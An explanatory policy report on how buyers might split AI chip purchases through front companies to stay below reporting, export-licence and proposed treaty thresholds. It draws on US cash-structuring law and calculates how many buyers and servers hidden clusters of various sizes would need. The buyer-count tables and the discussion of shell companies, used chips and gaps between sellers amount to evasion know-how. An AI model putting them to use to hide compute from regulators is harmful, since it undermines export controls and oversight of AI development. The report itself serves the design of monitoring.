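# Splitting AI chip purchases to stay below reporting and screening thresholds

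## What structuring is, and how buying chips differs from depositing cash

Structuring means splitting one transaction into smaller ones so that none is large enough to trigger a report or check. The term comes from American banking law, where it describes breaking up a large sum of cash so that no bank reports it to the government. The same idea applies to any goods whose sale attracts official attention above a certain size. These goods include accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for training and running artificial intelligence. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example.

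Governments have two reasons to want to know who holds AI chips in bulk. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so its officials look for diversion, the movement of lawfully sold chips to a buyer or place that the seller or the law did not permit. Some researchers also want governments to limit AI development itself. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty under which states would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use. They think this is practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, and because a developer needs thousands of them to build the most capable models.

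A group that wanted to assemble a large cluster without officials noticing might buy its chips in many small lots through fronts, which are people or companies that buy in their own names for a hidden buyer. Bank regulators have dealt with the cash version of this for decades. Their rules are a useful starting point for judging whether a monitor of chip sales would notice such purchases, although chips differ from cash in important ways.

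### The law of cash structuring

A US bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) when someone pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in one business day, whether or not the bank suspects anything. People could easily avoid the report by splitting a deposit if banks looked at each one alone, so the regulations include an aggregation rule, which requires related transactions to be added together before they are compared with a threshold. Under eCFR's *Aggregation*, a page of the government's online edition of federal regulations, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. All the bank's domestic branches count together, and a deposit made at night or over a weekend counts towards the next business day. The total resets each business day and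 excludes whatever the same person deposits at another bank.

Whether a bank must add separate cash deposits together depends largely on what it knows. In an example from FinCEN, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, someone deposits $5,000 in cash into a personal account and, later the same day, $6,000 into an employer's account. If the bank knows that one person made both deposits, it must report the $11,000 total. It is harder to decide whether to combine deposits by separate companies. FinCEN considered a group of separately incorporated businesses with one main owner, who had signing authority over every account, and whose staff were all paid from a single account. Whether the deposits were made on behalf of one person depended on all the facts, not on common ownership alone. Anyone trying to link chip orders from nominally separate companies would face the same difficulty.

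Filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) requires judgement. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to file one when a transaction "involves or aggregates at least $5,000 in funds or other assets" and the bank has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer designed the transaction to evade a reporting rule, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and is out of character for that customer. The rule covers funds and assets of any kind, so a wire transfer can require a SAR just as a cash deposit can. The bank must file within 30 days of first detecting the facts, or within 60 if it has not identified a suspect, and it may not tell the customer.

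Splitting is also a crime in itself. Congress created the offence in 1986. Govinfo's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (31 U.S.C. 5324) forbids anyone to cause a bank to omit a report or file a false one, to structure a transaction, or to help someone else do so, if the purpose is to evade the reporting requirements. The section also covers cash paid to businesses outside finance and cash that travellers carry across the border. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender was breaking another federal law at the same time or the splitting was part of a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000 in twelve months.

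The offence of structuring covers much more conduct than the aggregation rule does. In answers issued jointly with the federal bank regulators, FinCEN (2025) restated that a person can commit it alone or with others, in any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days. Someone who deposits $9,900 on each of several days does not trigger a CTR, because the bank has no duty to add the days together. FinCEN has explained that this is still structuring if the depositor intended to avoid the report.

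Prosecutors must therefore show purpose, and amounts alone rarely show it. *Appendix G* of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) manual discusses a customer who deposits $9,900 on a Monday and another $9,900 that Wednesday. It warns bank staff not to assume that this is structuring and tells them to look at the account's history and the nature of the transactions. Similarly, the 2025 answers say that sums close to $10,000 do not by themselves oblige a bank to file a SAR. Physical traces can help. According to the appendix, money orders from an earlier round of splitting often have consecutive numbers, the same handwriting or the same small stamp.

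A chip rule copied from the CTR alone would add up only one buyer's orders from one seller over a short period. Like the CTR, it would miss orders split among several buyers or sellers, or spread over a longer period, unless someone also had a duty to look for signs of a common purpose.

### The dollar thresholds in 2025 and 2026

Both thresholds were still in force in autumn 2026, but they may change. In January 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 30–24 for a bill that would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000, adjust it for inflation every five years and raise some SAR thresholds from $5,000 to $10,000, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills* (2026). In September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said his department might raise the thresholds itself, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their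 Customers* (2026).

The threshold has been lowered along part of the Mexican border. The Treasury can order extra reporting in a named area for up to 180 days at a time, and FinCEN has done so there since early 2025. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes the latest order, which runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027. Firms that cash cheques, change currency or transmit money in certain districts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. The statute behind such orders also lets the Treasury cover transfers of funds as well as cash, and businesses outside finance.

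Ordinary bank transfers fall under separate record-keeping rules, with thresholds of $3,000. These rules require a bank to keep identifying information and pass it on with the payment, but not to report each transfer to the government. In November 2026, FinCEN dropped a proposal to lower the threshold to $250 for some cross-border transfers, which had been pending for six years (Keely, 2026, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*). The $3,000 thresholds remain (EconoTimes, 2026, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*).

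### Measuring chips

Rules about chips mostly count units or computing power, so dollars are of little use for comparing an order with a threshold. US export rules use a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a chip does when it trains a model. The formula for total processing performance (TPP) includes a factor of 2 because engineers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. An H100 performs about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. It works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as long, so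 its TPP stays about the same.

Chips of different generations can then be added together in H100-equivalents, each being the computing capacity of one H100. Nvidia's older A100 has a TPP of 4,992, which makes it roughly a third of an H100-equivalent. The conversion is approximate because TPP is a theoretical peak and leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect how fast a cluster trains a model.

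The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. In TPP, that limit is about 253,000.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Price is the most obvious difference. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. A single chip costs about three times the CTR threshold and slightly more than the $30,000 in the House bill. Businesses outside finance must also report cash receipts above $10,000, so buying even one H100 with cash would trigger a report.

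Most buyers, however, pay by bank transfer, which the CTR does not cover. A company could wire $5 million for servers without triggering a CTR, so it would have no reason to split the payment to avoid one. The bank would keep a record of the transfer and would have to file a SAR if the payment seemed suspicious. But banks have no duty to count chips, and chip dealers are not on FinCEN's list of businesses with SAR duties, which covers banks, casinos, brokers, insurers and other financial firms. Section 5324 would not apply to a buyer who split orders to stay under a limit on chips, because the offence requires an intent to evade the currency reports or bank records named in the section. Any penalty would have to come from export law or from whatever rule set the chip limit.

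Chip thresholds can also apply to the number of chips in one place, rather than to a sale. The CTR measures a flow, the cash that passes through one bank in a day. If a chip rule applies to single sales or shipments, splitting could work much as it does with cash. But the treaty limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to a stock, so forty chips bought in forty separate orders still count as forty once they are in the same room. A reporting rule in the United States once took a similar approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which a later order revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. That computing threshold equals about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

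A limit on how many chips someone may hold is only as effective as inspectors' ability to find them. Ansari points out that export controls rely on the ability to check who is using a chip after its sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but provide neither ability. Because chips are physical objects, a monitor has some help with this that a bank investigator lacks.

Cash is interchangeable. Banknotes have serial numbers, but tellers do not write them down, and nobody needs the original notes once the money is in an account. Accelerators also have serial numbers, and manufacturers and dealers have commercial reasons to record them, such as warranty claims. If a chip turns up in an unexpected place, an investigator can trace it to its first buyer, provided that the seller kept a record of the serial number and the investigator can examine the chip.

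Accelerators also need electricity. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Utilities already meter large sites, and infrared imaging can detect the heat from an undeclared data centre. Neither method identifies AI work on its own, because a climate simulation can use power in much the same way. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm, so its value as evidence is uncertain.

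The most important difference is probably that the chips have to work together. A launderer can spend money while it is still spread across a hundred accounts, but a hundred chips kept in separate places cannot train a large model, because training spreads one calculation over many chips that must keep exchanging results over fast connections. The buyer therefore has to bring the chips together, and each step in doing so may create a convergence point, which is anything that separately bought chips come to share, such as a payer, a building, a network or staff. This advantage for enforcement could shrink with distributed training, in which chips at separate sites work on the same model. Ansari counts this method among the main threats to controls on computing power. It would not need one large building, though the sites would still need a network between them.

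Cash investigators have one advantage that chip monitors may lack, because every bank files its reports with the same agency, which can compare them. A chip dealer sees only its own orders, and unless dealers report to a common body, nobody can add up a buyer's orders across dealers.

### Buying chips and renting them

A developer can also rent computing power from a cloud provider. In some papers, "compute structuring" means splitting that rental among several providers so that none of them sees the full amount. Know-your-customer rules would require providers to verify who rents large amounts of computing power and why. Under such rules, Ansari writes, a customer whom one provider turns away can spread the work over several others, or over several countries.

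A monitor has quite different evidence when a customer rents chips from a cloud provider. The provider keeps the chips, knows where they are and can cut the customer off. Its billing records show the type of chip, the hours of use and the network layout. Ansari reports a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. However, each provider has records only of its own customers. Software that recognises AI training from signs such as power draw and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but that was in cooperative settings, and accuracy falls when a customer splits the training across several providers.

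A seller cannot track chips after delivery. No billing record shows what the buyer does with them, and cloud providers' records do not cover machines on the buyer's own premises. But the buyer must house, power and connect the hardware, which someone who splits rentals does not have to do. To catch split rentals, a monitor mainly needs providers to compare their accounts, while catching split purchases requires sales records that can be linked and a way to find the chips afterwards.

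## Which thresholds and checks a small chip purchase can fall below

For most sales of accelerators, whether US export law requires a licence depends on where the chips are going and who will use them, not on the size of the order. If a licence is required, it is required even for a single chip. A size limit in force since November 2026 applies instead to the computing power that overseas data centres provide to companies from certain countries. A proposed treaty would limit how many chips anyone could keep together outside a monitored site. The nearest thing to a purchase threshold was a yearly allowance for each recipient, which the government never enforced and has now repealed.

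In the table, "listed countries" means Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran.

| Rule | What it counts | For whom | Period | Are related purchases added up? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre limit | Access to more than 12 million TPP, about 758 H100s | Companies based in listed countries, or with a parent there | None; it measures current or expected access | Yes, across linked data centres; unclear across separate customers | In force since 19 November 2026 |
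| Purchases for companies from listed countries | Every advanced chip | The same companies, including their subsidiaries abroad | None | No need, as there is no minimum | In force |
| Five-country licence | Every advanced chip sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | All recipients except those with a US headquarters or parent | None | No need, as there is no minimum | In force since 19 November 2026 |
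| Reports on exempt shipments to the five countries | Quantity, TPP and parties to each transaction | Recipients with a US headquarters or parent | Monthly | Not automatically, but reports name the ultimate parents | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Low Processing Performance exception | Up to 26.9 million TPP, about 1,700 H100s | Each final recipient | Calendar year | Yes for one recipient, not across separate recipients | Repealed; never enforced |
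| Low-value shipments exception | Dollar value of an order | Each recipient, for goods other than advanced AI chips | Per order and per calendar year | Yes for one recipient; splitting an order is banned | In force |
| Draft treaty | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Anyone outside a monitored facility | None; it measures chips held | Yes, if the chips share a place, a fast link or a task | Proposed |

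### The limit on remote access

By the mid-2020s, companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading chip importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the export rules, responded with an interim final rule, a kind of rule that takes effect before the agency considers public comments.

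The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies from listed countries. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' scores. Each new generation takes fewer chips to exceed the limit. National Law Review estimates that 758 H100s would exceed it, as would 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 of its B300s.

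The limit measures how much computing power one group of customers can use, whoever owns the chips, so it does not give permission to buy 757 H100s. A data centre in Norway with 50,000 H100s and no customers from listed countries would count as zero. A company in Shanghai buying ten H100s would need a licence under other rules, which have no minimum.

Operators cannot get under the limit simply by dividing the chips among several buildings, because BIS counts access across "linked data centers" together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that these are facilities whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them. The count does not restart after a day or a year, as it does under the rules for cash.

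It is less clear what happens when several restricted customers use the same data centre. Suppose that two unrelated Chinese companies each rent the equivalent of 400 H100s from one operator. Each has about 6.3 million TPP, and together they have about 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule does not clearly settle whether to combine them, although the firm also advises operators to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS as counting the access that "companies within the IFR's scope" receive at a data centre, which fits the combined reading better. (IFR stands for interim final rule.)

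The rule puts more pressure on sellers to ask questions than the cash rules put on banks, which only have to combine deposits they know are related. A chip seller must obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule also covers computing power for a customer outside the listed countries who trains or supplies models for a user inside them.

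The duty continues after delivery. If an operator bought its chips lawfully and later gives restricted customers access above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. This applies even if the chips never move and the operator had no part in importing them. Data centres that were already serving such customers on a significant scale have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, though the rule does not define "significant". The only exemption is for computing power used only to recommend products or content, and the supplier must report that use to BIS.

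The limit may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside the export regulations. BIS also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed a change in the law. The House passed such a bill, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but it has not become law.

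### Exports that need a licence from the first chip

A front company that buys chips for a Chinese company gains no exemption by keeping the order small. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to export advanced chips for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country. Its guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that this includes their subsidiaries elsewhere, as Crowell & Moring (2026) reports. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also reads the rule to cover any export in which such a company bought the chips, "directly or indirectly", or used more than half of a data centre's computing power.

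BIS says the rule has always meant this, and it advises companies that have broken it to report themselves. National Law Review questions this because the 2023 rule did not expressly cover supplying computing power as a service. That objection is much weaker when a front buys the chips themselves for a barred company, since this is plainly an indirect purchase.

Splitting a purchase might still make each order look ordinary to the seller, but every shipment would need a licence. The monitor has to find out who is really buying. Adding up the chips can help with that, but a sale can be unlawful however few chips are involved.

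The November rule extended this approach to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an elevated risk of diversion. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries or move them within one, whatever the intended use. Holland & Knight adds that the United Arab Emirates has a similar requirement, except for transactions that involve only approved parties. For most other countries outside the groups that US law already restricts, exporters need a licence only if the user or the use is restricted.

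Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt in the five countries if the supplier reports the transactions to BIS each month. The reports must name the parties, their ultimate parents and any further users, and give the final destination, product, TPP, quantity and date, according to National Law Review (2026). Because every supplier reports to BIS, the agency could add up one parent's purchases from several suppliers. The reports need not include serial numbers, so an investigator who found a stray chip would still need the seller's records to trace it.

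Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### The repealed yearly allowance

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Its Low Processing Performance exception let each "ultimate consignee", the person or company that finally receives the goods, import up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per calendar year without a licence. The White House described this as roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

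Dividing a recipient's order into more shipments would have made no difference to the total. As Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains, the exception allowed any number of shipments as long as their sum stayed within the limit. JD Supra describes three further safeguards:

- The recipient had to sign a certification before using the exception, and BIS had to receive it within 30 days of the export.
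- The recipient had to tell BIS on reaching the yearly maximum.
- BIS had to receive notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s.

Shell companies were the obvious weakness because each recipient had its own allowance. A hidden buyer with several shell companies would have had several allowances unless BIS recognised that the companies belonged together. The certifications would have given investigators a signed statement from each company, but a false statement would not have identified the buyer behind it. Banks have the same difficulty linking deposits by separate companies to one owner.

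There is no record of how well the exception would have worked, because BIS never enforced the worldwide licence duty and exporters did not need an exception to it. A&O Shearman reports that BIS suspended enforcement of the whole AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it.

The new data-centre limit is less than half the old allowance, and the law firm WilmerHale expects it to affect more companies. But the old allowance applied to deliveries in one year, so the same recipient could have built up about 5,100 H100s over three years. The new limit applies to the total computing power available to restricted customers at one time, excluding chips that only other customers use.

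### Export rules that add things up

The Export Administration Regulations contain an explicit ban on splitting orders, but it is part of a licence exception that does not cover advanced AI chips. The exception, in section 740.3, allows exporters to send low-value shipments of certain goods to many countries without a licence. Each category of goods has a dollar limit per order. Exporters may not present a larger order as several small ones, or divide it among shipments, to get under the limit, and neither they nor their customers may adjust orders for that purpose.

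The section also caps the value of goods in one category that an exporter can send to the same recipient in a calendar year at twelve times the limit for one order. An investigator can check this from shipping records without proving why anyone chose a particular order size. The ban on splitting requires evidence that the orders were really a single order, but it applies even when the yearly total is low. A chip rule could use both, though buyers could still get around a yearly cap for each recipient by ordering through several shell companies.

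BIS has also tried to add up ownership stakes. Its Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended export restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned, "individually or in the aggregate", by parties on lists such as the Entity List, which names foreign parties subject to extra licensing. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a buyer and another owned 25 percent, the restrictions would apply even though neither had a majority. BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), and PRIA's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* refers to a further extension. Even in force, the rule would not catch a front company whose owners have no recorded connection with the hidden buyer.

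### The proposed limit of sixteen chips

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, would set a much lower limit of 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Chips would count as together if they were in the same place, if they had a connection above a set bandwidth, or if their owner had networked them to work on the same task.

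The three tests cover different ways of dividing a cluster. Chips in one building would count even if nobody had connected them, so an inspector would not need to prove what they were for. Chips in different buildings would count if a fast enough link connected them or if they worked together over a slower one.

The chip limit is low because even a small cluster can do a lot of training if it runs for long enough. The draft would also ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Sixteen H100s can in theory perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, so they would take two years of continuous running to reach that total. In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely sustain their peak speed. The chip limit still exempts most hobbyists, who could not afford that many chips.

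Two standard servers with eight H100s each would exactly reach the limit, and by National Law Review's estimates of total processing performance (TPP), one server with eight B200s would exceed it. With a limit this low, a monitor would have to track single servers in offices and universities as well as large data centres.

### Sales inside the United States

None of these export rules requires a seller to report an ordinary sale inside the United States to the government. The new data-centre limit applies only to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. A US company that sends chips to its own data centre in Malaysia will therefore appear in a monthly report, but it can install the same chips in Texas without being reported.

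*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), caps shipments of certain chips to China at half the volume that the seller supplies to US customers. Licence applicants therefore need to know their total US sales, and BIS has a reason to ask for the figure. But a total would not show whether 5,000 chips went to one buyer or to fifty, and a seller that exports nothing to China has no reason to apply. Proposed new reporting duties would fill part of this gap.

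### Sellers' own checks

Sellers sometimes examine large orders more closely than the law requires. Nvidia reportedly inspected a customer's site after an order worth about $120 million. At $31,000 per chip, that would buy nearly 3,900 H100s, or fewer if the price included servers. One inspection does not show how large an order must be before Nvidia inspects the customer. A company has good reason to keep that threshold private, because buyers could keep their orders below it.

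A size-based check also depends on the seller knowing which orders are for the same buyer. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, so it may not know that several modest orders are for one customer.

Other checks concern the data centre. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to pay particular attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a 10-megawatt site could power at most about 14,000 of them, and fewer once servers and cooling are included. This advice would draw attention to a large site however its owner bought the chips, but a site well above the 12 million TPP limit could still use too little power to stand out.

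Nvidia has also told data-centre operators that 51 percent of their business must come from companies outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. That resembles BIS's test of whether a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, but a percentage does not limit the number of chips. If business is measured by computing power, an operator with 10,000 H100s could provide 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still meet Nvidia's condition. Those chips would total about 77.5 million TPP, more than six times the limit in the November rule.

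## How many buyers, transactions and used chips a large cluster needs

A hidden cluster might need anywhere from one buyer to more than 40,000, depending mainly on its size and on how much each buyer can purchase without attracting attention. If each buyer can purchase at most 16 H100-equivalents, 19 buyers could supply a cluster big enough to break the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Matching all the computing power that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used at the end of 2025 would take about 41,000 buyers. These counts are calculated from public figures, and some of the inputs are guesses.

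### From a training run to a number of chips

Researchers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The number of chips then depends on how fast each chip works and how long the run lasts:

Chips = training operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, counting multiplications and additions separately. Utilisation, the share of this peak speed that the chips sustain over the whole run, is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data, one another and repairs. The estimates below assume 40 percent utilisation and a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Both figures are guesses because a monitor would not know a hidden group's schedule or how well its engineers had tuned the software.

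On these assumptions, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations during the run. Three cluster sizes show how widely the answer varies.

The treaty-size cluster can perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level above which the draft treaty would ban training, in 100 days. It needs about 293 H100s, which is small by 2025 standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. By the same formula, training them in 100 days would take roughly 1,200 and 1,500 H100s. The treaty's limit of 16 chips is far below all of these numbers.

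The Grok 4-size cluster could train a model comparable to xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and lists it as the largest known training run. The formula gives about 146,000 H100s for this cluster. Other developers may have trained larger models since, but they publish little about their training.

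The xAI-size cluster is 660,000 H100-equivalents. This figure is based on Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), not on the formula. The paper estimates that xAI had between 600,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents in use for all purposes at the end of 2025. In 100 days, 660,000 could perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, or four and a half times as many as the Grok 4 run used. By coincidence, 660,000 is also the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) of all the AI computing power smuggled into China through 2025.

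The formula can be checked against a separate estimate by Epoch AI, which calculates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. That estimate is based on xAI's disclosures about an earlier model and assumptions about how much xAI scaled up. Spread over 100 days, it implies about 102,500 chips, 30 percent fewer than the formula gives. The two Epoch figures agree only if xAI's chips sustained about 57 percent of their 16-bit peak. Epoch warns that xAI's public statements are often vague, so neither figure is precise.

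### Buyers, servers and money

The next table divides the size of each cluster by three caps: the treaty limit of 16 H100-equivalents, the 758 H100s that just exceed the data-centre limit, and the roughly 1,700 in the repealed yearly allowance. It treats each cap as the most a single buyer could obtain without a report or check, although none is a purchase limit in force today.

| | Treaty-size cluster | Grok 4-size cluster | xAI-size cluster |
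|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 293 | about 146,000 | 660,000 |
| Buyers, at 16 each | 19 | about 9,100 | about 41,000 |
| Buyers, at 758 each | 1 | about 193 | about 871 |
| Buyers, at 1,700 each | 1 | about 86 | about 388 |
| Servers with eight H100s | 37 | about 18,300 | 82,500 |
| Cost of those servers, new | $9–12 million | $4.6–5.9 billion | $21–26 billion |
| Servers with eight B200s | 17 | about 8,100 | about 36,400 |
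| Cost of those servers, new | $7–9 million | $3.2–4.0 billion | $15–18 billion |

The costs are based on prices that IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, collected from third-party guides in August 2026. Those prices were $250,000 to $320,000 for a server with eight H100s and $400,000 to $500,000 for one with eight B200s. The costs exclude the building, the power supply and the network between servers.

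The number of transactions lies between the number of buyers and the number of servers. At the 758-chip cap, a Grok 4-size cluster would take about 193 transactions if every buyer placed one order, and about 18,300 if every server were sold separately. Under the 16-chip cap the range is narrow, because no buyer could purchase more than two servers.

The pace of buying also matters to a monitor. If the group bought all the chips for a Grok 4-size cluster within a year, at 16 chips per buyer, it would need 25 new buyers every day. At 758 chips per buyer, it would need a new buyer only about every two days, but each would spend $24 million to $30 million. Sixteen chips fill two servers, which would be an ordinary purchase for a university or a medium-sized company, but few businesses without a data centre have a reason to spend $24 million on servers. Raising the cap on chips per buyer therefore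 reduces the number of orders but makes each one more conspicuous.

With newer chips, a cluster needs fewer machines but just as many buyers, because all three caps count computing power. Newer hardware would be harder to buy in small lots under the treaty limit, since a single server with eight B200s exceeds it. Nvidia also sells its latest chips in racks of 72. If the chips in a GB300 rack are about as fast as the B300s in the export-rule estimates, one rack equals roughly 245 H100-equivalents, and two racks would be more than enough for the treaty-size cluster. IntuitionLabs found that such a rack sells for $3 million to $6.5 million. A group trying to stay under a very low cap would therefore depend on older servers, many of which will be second-hand.

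Even the larger clusters are fairly small compared with the whole market for new hardware. Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion*, a release from the research firm IDC, put sales of servers with AI chips or other graphics processors at $68.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If sales continued at that rate for a year, new H100 servers for a Grok 4-size cluster would account for about 2 percent of them. The xAI-size cluster, built from B200s, would account for 5 to 7 percent, and the treaty-size cluster's share would round to zero.

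Buying chips to train one model also costs much more than renting them. Epoch AI estimates that renting the computing to train Grok 4 would have cost about $490 million, at around $2 per H100-hour. Buying the H100 servers in the table would cost nine to twelve times as much, though the group would still own them after training.

### How far the assumptions move the count

The formula has several inputs that a monitor cannot observe. The next table changes them for the Grok 4-size cluster.

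| Assumption | H100-equivalents | Buyers at 16 | Buyers at 758 | Buyers at 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% utilisation, 16-bit, 100 days | 146,000 | 9,100 | 193 | 86 |
| 30% utilisation | 195,000 | 12,200 | 257 | 115 |
| 50% utilisation | 117,000 | 7,300 | 154 | 69 |
| Epoch AI's 246 million chip-hours | 102,500 | 6,400 | 135 | 60 |
| 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation | 58,000 | 3,700 | 77 | 34 |
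| A run of 365 days | 40,000 | 2,500 | 53 | 24 |
| 365 days, 8-bit and 50% utilisation | 16,000 | 1,000 | 21 | 9 |

The length of the training run affects the number of chips needed more than any other input. A group that can wait a year needs just over a quarter of the chips it would need for a 100-day run. Companies competing commercially have reason to avoid such long runs, because a rival may release a better model before the run ends, but a hidden group may not face that competition.

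The number of buyers needed also depends on the number format used in training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50 percent utilisation when they estimate what models cost to train. On that assumption, 117 H100s could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 100 days, and the treaty-size cluster would need eight buyers at the lowest cap instead of 19.

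Replacing broken chips slightly raises the number of buyers needed. Meta recorded 148 chip failures among 16,384 H100s during 54 days of training, according to *Used GPUs for AI*, by Philpot of the computing company Luxor Technology. Philpot puts the annual failure rate at about 9 percent, but Meta's figures work out nearer 6 percent. At Meta's rate, a Grok 4-size cluster would lose about 2,400 chips in 100 days. Replacing them would take three more buyers at the 758-chip cap, or about 150 at the 16-chip cap.

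Together, these changes to the inputs reduce the number of chips needed for a Grok 4-size cluster about twelvefold, from 195,000 to 16,000. The choice of cap changes the number of buyers by a factor of more than 100, and the xAI-size cluster is over 2,000 times as large as the treaty-size one. The number of buyers therefore depends most on the cluster and the threshold, and an estimate of "hundreds of fronts" is hard to interpret without both.

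The sizes also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 by May 2026. With a fixed cap of 758 H100-equivalents per buyer, a hidden group trying to match the largest site would have needed about 132 buyers in September 2024 and about 1,000 in May 2026. Meanwhile, smaller clusters become more useful. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations more capable each year. A monitor worried about what a model can do, rather than whether it matches the industry leaders, would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

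### How many used chips come up for sale

A rule that covered only sales of new chips would miss any chips a group bought second-hand. The size of this gap depends on how many used chips are for sale, and there is no good count of them.

The world's total stock is better known. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and that perhaps 12 million to 16 million of them were running, because installation takes months. Epoch's smuggling study implies a total of about 22 million, since it describes 660,000 as roughly 3 percent of the world's stock. *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, though Epoch thinks there have been too few to matter much.

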